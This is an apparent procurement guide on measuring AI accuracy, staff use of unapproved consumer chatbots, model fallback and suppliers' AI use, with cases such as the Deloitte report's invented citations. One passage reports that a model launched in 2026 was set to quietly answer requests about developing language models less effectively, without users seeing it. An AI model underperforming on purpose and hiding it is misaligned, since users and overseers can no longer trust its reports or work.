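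That statement will be useful to buyers, who now often get no performance figures. But the provider chooses the measure, and it might report the share of documents its system reads correctly when the agency needs to know the share of claims the system decides correctly. A buyer can avoid this by specifying the measure in its tender.

The organization using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. Banks and insurers can meet their duty to monitor the system by following their existing governance rules. Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance,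 must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

A buyer can become a provider under the EU AI Act without intending to. If a bank sets up a general-purpose chatbot to judge loan applications, it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 15 then applies to the bank itself. The bank would have to document and declare the accuracy of a system whose underlying model it can't inspect. It should either buy a product made for the purpose or not use the chatbot for those decisions.

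These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed above, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agency that buys in 2027 should use its contract to require the accuracy declaration, since the Act may not yet oblige the vendor to supply one.

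Delays in the technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, but the Commission asked them for ways to choose and measure accuracy. No harmonised standard sets a minimum accuracy, such as 95 percent.

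### A diagnostic device and a note-taking tool

Medicine has the clearest numerical requirements, but only for some products. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Under goals set before the trial, sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device identifies, had to exceed 85 percent, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device clears, had to exceed 82.5 percent. The results were 87.2 and 90.7 percent.

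A hospital can use those two numbers to estimate how many errors the device would make among its own patients. In 1,000 patients of whom 240 have the disease, the device would miss about 31 and refer about 71 unnecessarily. If only 100 have it, the device would miss about 13 and refer about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be mistaken. These estimates are uncertain. The plausible range for sensitivity ran from 82 to 91 percent, so the device would have failed a pass rule as strict as the benefits agency's.

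Hospitals have fared worse with products that reached them without such a trial. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a widely used tool from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the tool missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a common measure of how well a tool separates sick patients from others, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

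AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, are now the more common purchase. They listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. In the United States, the FDA generally doesn't review tools that only produce records. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2025) says that a product that summarizes the conversation is likely to count as a medical device. It asks for such products to be registered in at least Class I, the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers largely self-certify their compliance.

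Under the guidance, the vendor must prepare a clinical safety case. The hospital must prepare its own for the way it will use the product, along with a data protection assessment. Clinicians have to check each note before it enters the record. The guidance sets no maximum error rate, nor anything comparable to the two goals in the eye-disease trial.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) shows why a hospital should set a minimum reliability requirement for AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and found invented content in 1.47 percent of the sentences. They judged 44 percent of those errors to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the source transcripts, and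 about a sixth of those omissions were major.

The low error rates per sentence add up because each note had about 29 sentences. There was one major invention for roughly every five notes, and almost two major omissions for every three notes. At that rate, a clinic that records 200 consultations a day would have about 37 major inventions in its notes each day. If clinicians caught 80 percent of them, seven or eight a day would still enter patients' records.

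These figures are higher than a good current product should produce. They are averages across 18 experimental setups using a model that is now old, and the researchers reduced major errors below published rates for human note-takers by improving the instructions and workflow. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells an AI scribe, so a buyer would want to see someone else repeat the result. Human note-takers are still the right comparison, because doctors' own notes also leave things out.

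Vendors' claims about rare errors deserve particular suspicion. Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its clinical summaries had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. To support that claim, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

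A hospital could run a much smaller test. Two clinicians could compare 300 unedited AI-drafted notes with the recordings to measure how good the product is, then repeat the check on notes that doctors have approved to see how many errors will reach patients' records. The hospital could base its minimum on the approved notes, for example by requiring that no more than one in 50 contain a major error. It could also check a sample of notes that doctors wrote unaided to find out whether meeting that minimum would be an improvement.

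## When staff use consumer tools beside the approved one

A hospital can test its approved note-taking tool and still not know how its doctors write their notes, because any of them can paste a transcript into a free chatbot on a phone. Similarly, the benefits agency's acceptance test, contract and monthly samples cover only the claims system it bought, but some caseworkers may draft decisions with their own ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accounts instead.

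### What differs between free, paid and enterprise plans

An agency that knows a caseworker used ChatGPT may still not know which model wrote the draft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describe the model differences for ordinary chats in autumn 2026. Luna is the cheapest model in its family, and Astra is more capable than Sol.

| | Free and Go (a low-cost plan) | Plus (paid, personal) | Enterprise |
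|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
| Strongest option | Luna with more thinking | GPT-6 Sol at "High" | GPT-6 Astra, if administrators allow it |
| Limits on text chats | None, apart from abuse checks | Limits on thinking, after which another model may take over | Virtually none for the basic models |
| Who can restrict the models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the customer's administrators |

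OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the free plan, but its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna for free users from October.

The gap in accuracy between the free and paid models may be modest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6. Answers with factual errors were 62 percent less common with the free Luna, and 68 percent less common with the paid Sol, than with an older model. For every 100 faulty answers from the older model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32.

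Consumer and business plans differ in what happens to the text users enter. In 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on those from business accounts. Anthropic kept personal conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. ChatGPT saves uploaded documents to the user's Library for later use, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). An employer with an enterprise plan can usually set its own retention period and export conversations for its records, but it gets no logs from an employee's personal account.

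Microsoft's Copilot Chat is the only generative AI site that Ontario's government approves for its staff. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that staff who opened it in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their work accounts could bypass the feature that keeps their text out of training.

No ChatGPT plan is a good way to keep a tested version. OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the model behind the "Instant" setting can change. Users can select an older model by name while OpenAI still offers it, but a name may cover more than one version. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but not in its work and coding tools. A buyer that needs a fixed version must use a dated snapshot through the developer interface or a model with downloadable weights.

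### When a request goes to another model

A person can also start a conversation with one model and finish it with another. When subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model for safety reasons. For requests about developing advanced language models, Fable would instead answer less effectively, and the system card said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). After criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

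According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged requests about biology or model development currently go to Opus 5, and those about attack techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The safeguards also check files and search results, and Anthropic acknowledges that they flag some harmless requests, so a toxicology report in a disability claim might trigger a switch.

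Suppose 5 percent of claims trigger one. The second model gets 12 percent of those claims wrong, and Fable gets 3 percent of the rest wrong. The overall error rate would be 3.45 percent, which the agency would hardly notice, but claimants with complicated medical evidence would face four times the usual risk of a wrong draft.

Falling back to the second model might make little difference to the agency, since Opus 5 led the October leaderboard on Vals AI's food-aid questions. The agency can find out by including medical claims in its test and recording which model answered each one.

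Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. This suits an agency that wants to use only the model it tested, since a caseworker can finish the claim by hand. In products that integrators build through Anthropic's developer interface, switching is off unless the integrator sets it up. While it is off, a flagged request returns an ordinary success code with a reason for stopping. Software that doesn't check the reason could pass an empty or unfinished draft to a caseworker, so the agency should test for that too.

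### What mixed use does to the error rate

Suppose 60 of 100 caseworkers use the approved system, which gets 3 percent of drafts wrong, and 40 use free tools that get 12 percent wrong. If they all handle the same number of claims, the agency's error rate is

0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.6%

That is more than twice the rate in the acceptance test. If 45 caseworkers used free tools, the rate would be 7.05 percent, above the agency's limit of 7 percent, even though the contractor had met every term of its contract.

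The monthly sample wouldn't reveal this because it consists of drafts from the approved system, which would still be wrong about 3 percent of the time. The agency would have to sample finished decisions from all caseworkers. It also wouldn't know how many of the free tools' errors caseworkers catch, because it plants its test errors in the approved system's queue.

Getting staff to use the approved system can reduce errors more than improving it. If the contractor cut the approved system's error rate from 3 to 1 percent, the agency's overall rate would fall from 6.6 to 5.4 percent. If half of the 40 moved to the approved system as it is, the overall rate would fall to 4.8 percent.

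The free tool's error rate, four times that of the approved one, is only an assumption, and OpenAI's August figures suggest that the difference between models alone would not explain such a large gap. Most of it would have to come from the free tool's lack of internal handbooks, claim records and instructions. The agency can measure the gap by running 100 of its test claims, with personal details removed, through the free tools its staff use. If the free tools are more accurate, mixed use is lowering the error rate and the agency has approved the wrong product.

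Even if the average error rate were tolerable, claimants would be treated unequally. In the example, a claimant whose file goes to one of the 40 is four times as likely to get a wrong draft as someone in the same position whose file goes to one of the 60. If the first claimant appeals, the agency may be unable to tell which tool produced the draft. It then can't look for other claims with the same fault, as it could with a faulty version of the approved system.

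Confidential data is a separate problem because pasting it into a consumer tool discloses it, however good the answer is. At the bank that drafts suspicious-activity reports, an investigator who pasted a case file into a personal account could break the law on who may know about a report.

### How common unapproved use is

Some of the best evidence comes from Ontario, where auditors had network records and didn't need to rely on what staff said. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of the province's 55,000 public servants visited some 400 AI-related websites. Copilot Chat, the approved tool, accounted for 6 percent of their use of popular generative AI sites, and unapproved sites accounted for the other 94 percent. The records don't show how much of this use was for work, and some of the sites plainly had nothing to do with work. The records also exclude use on personal phones.

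*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals in Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey said they used AI tools their organization had not sanctioned, compared with 34 percent of professionals in all industries. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to professionals and recommends "fiduciary-grade" ones, so it benefits if employers distrust the free alternatives. But some people won't admit to breaking a rule, which would make the figures too low.

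The buyer needs the share of work done with unapproved tools for the error calculation, but surveys of this kind measure the share of people who use them. If a quarter of staff use unapproved tools for everything and the rest seldom use AI, most of the organization's AI output will come from tools it never tested.

New Zealand's Public Service Association, a trade union, surveyed 900 members. Of those who used AI, 94 percent said they had started on their own initiative, according to the NZ Herald. Employers may allow such use, so it doesn't necessarily break a rule. More worryingly, 58 percent had not been told what they must keep out of public tools.

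The highest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), which advertises the firm's advice on the subject, says that 44 percent of employees have used AI against their employer's policy. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 59 percent of the more than 1,000 US employees surveyed by Cybernews, which reviews security products, used unapproved tools. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 2,000 British and American employees use AI tools, approved or not, for work at least weekly. That figure comes from BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data leaks.

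Harmonic Security, another vendor, analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions and found that employees did 64.5 percent of their AI work on personal accounts. IT Brief Australia's *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* (2026) adds that 45.6 percent of personal AI activity took place on the employer's enterprise plan. Harmonic's customers may be unusual, but the second figure is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. It suggests that people often use whichever account is open. Since October 30, ChatGPT's phone apps have let users stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, which makes it easier to pick the wrong one.

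### Two cases in government

A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used the public ChatGPT service, which the department had not approved, to help draft a report for a court. The state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024) found that the worker had entered personal information about the case and that the report played down risks to the child.

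The department then reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's unit to see how far the practice had spread, and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. It had no record of which tool staff had used, so it had to judge from the writing. One sign in the original report was language that didn't fit the worker's training. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, and none had received specific training or guidance on generative AI.

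In the second case, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government files to a public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, none were classified, but they were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off security alerts, though only after the files had left, and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security. Senator Charles Grassley also wrote to the agency about them. Politico, which broke the story in January 2026, reported that Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT while the department blocked it for most other staff.

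### Whether a weak approved tool is to blame

Many people who study unapproved use blame the employer's own tool, arguing that conscientious staff will look for something better if it is slow, outdated or bad at the job. Butler similarly notes that new government software often takes a long time to approve, while free tools are available immediately. The Cybernews survey found that approved tools often fell short of what employees needed. The Department of War's demand for new models within 30 days would remove one cause of unapproved use.

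Approval does not guarantee quality. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 AI note-taking systems for health-care providers after a competition in which accuracy counted for 4 percent of the score. The agency set no minimum for accuracy, so a bidder could have scored zero on it and still won approval. In simulated consultations, 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. A doctor who used a good consumer tool instead of an approved system might have written better notes, but would have put the patient's privacy at risk.

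Ontario's chatbot figures fit the argument less well. All staff had been able to use Copilot Chat since October 2024, and it ran on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An old model therefore probably doesn't explain why it got only 6 percent of the use. Staff may have disliked the product built around the model, preferred one they already used at home, or not known why the choice mattered. Only 3 percent had taken the AI training course. The ministry had not analysed the low uptake, so nobody knows which explanation is right. Harmonic's finding that people also use enterprise plans for personal tasks suggests that habit and convenience also play a part.

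Staff preference is also weak evidence that a tool is better. The experienced programmers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The agency can ask caseworkers which tasks they take elsewhere, run 50 of those tasks through both tools, and have officers grade the results blind. If the approved system does worse, the agency should improve or replace it. If the two do equally well, training and easier access are likely to help more than a new purchase.

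### Bans, blocking and rules by task

Victoria's information commissioner ordered the department to ban child protection workers from using generative AI tools and to block their access to them. A ban is a sensible emergency measure where one careless sentence could affect a child's safety. Ontario's auditors recommended blocking unsafe sites, and noted that many banks, insurers and auditing firms already allow only approved ones. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA, told the Internal Revenue Service to use its traffic logs to find such sites and restrict access to them.

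Blocking consumer AI sites protects files on work computers but doesn't stop staff from using the tools on their phones. David Black writes in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones anyway. Since October 1, ChatGPT's iPhone app has been able to photograph several pages in a row and combine them into a PDF, so a caseworker could copy a whole paper file in a minute or two. An agency that blocks the sites may also lose the traffic records that show how much staff use them. Blocking works best when the agency also gives staff an approved tool for the same task.

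Australia has tried to combine a government chatbot with public AI tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools* describes GovAI Chat, which is for every federal public servant, and public tools that agencies may allow for information up to the OFFICIAL level, which covers routine government business. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) approves Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Napkin AI and "Anthropic", which is a company rather than a product. Offering several tools gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones. But unless the ministry tests them all, approved tools can produce the same mixed error rate as unapproved ones.

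Rules based on the sensitivity of information protect confidential data but don't prevent wrong answers. A caseworker could follow such a rule and still ask a public tool for the earnings limit for a single parent, since the question contains no personal data. If the tool gave last year's figure, the caseworker could refuse an eligible claimant. The agency therefore also needs a rule based on the task. It could allow any permitted tool for meeting agendas and first drafts of presentations, but require the tested system for anything that affects a claimant's eligibility or payment.

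Disclosure would help the agency trace errors. Australia's Department of Finance doesn't require staff to disclose AI use for routine drafting or summarizing that they review and approve, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. That saves paperwork, but routine drafts are most of what a benefits agency produces. The claims software could instead include a field for the tool and plan used for each decision, with the approved system filled in automatically. Some caseworkers would lie, especially if they could be punished for answering honestly, so the agency should treat the reported use as a minimum and compare it with its traffic records.

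AI features inside ordinary software make rules and disclosure harder to apply. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that people who use a grammar checker or report editor may not realize that it sends their text to an outside AI service. Staff can't disclose AI use they don't know about, so the agency has to find and switch off those features itself.

### AI that suppliers use

Suppliers' staff have the same tools and temptations, and the buyer can't see which tools they use. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract originally worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. In August 2025, an academic noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist, including two books attributed to a real law professor.

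In a letter later released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that the employment department had approved one use of AI. This was a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analysing computer code, run on the department's own Microsoft cloud account. Deloitte's team had also used two other tools to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. One was MyAssist, Deloitte's internal "enterprise grade" platform, which ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other was ChatGPT, but the letter doesn't specify the plan or model. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the errors but missed others.

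The case is therefore only partly about consumer tools. MyAssist kept the text confidential, but data protection doesn't prevent invented citations, and one of its two models was more than two years old. The letter doesn't show which tool produced which invented reference.

Deloitte had apologized for the citations, but in letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department said that the firm had "at no point" told it that AI was the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the original contract value, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded it. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Its list of changes to the report included a disclosure of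 only one AI use, the approved code analysis.

Contract rules often miss staff use of consumer tools. GSA's new clause, for example, leaves out AI that contractors use only internally. A buyer can require suppliers to name every AI tool that helps produce a deliverable, including the subscription plan and model, and to ask before adding another. But this requirement would depend on the supplier being honest and knowing which tools its staff and subcontractors use.

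The buyer can check the work even if the supplier discloses nothing. If a tenth of a report's citations are false, a buyer who looks up 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. A junior official can do this in an afternoon, and the contract can make the final payment depend on the result.
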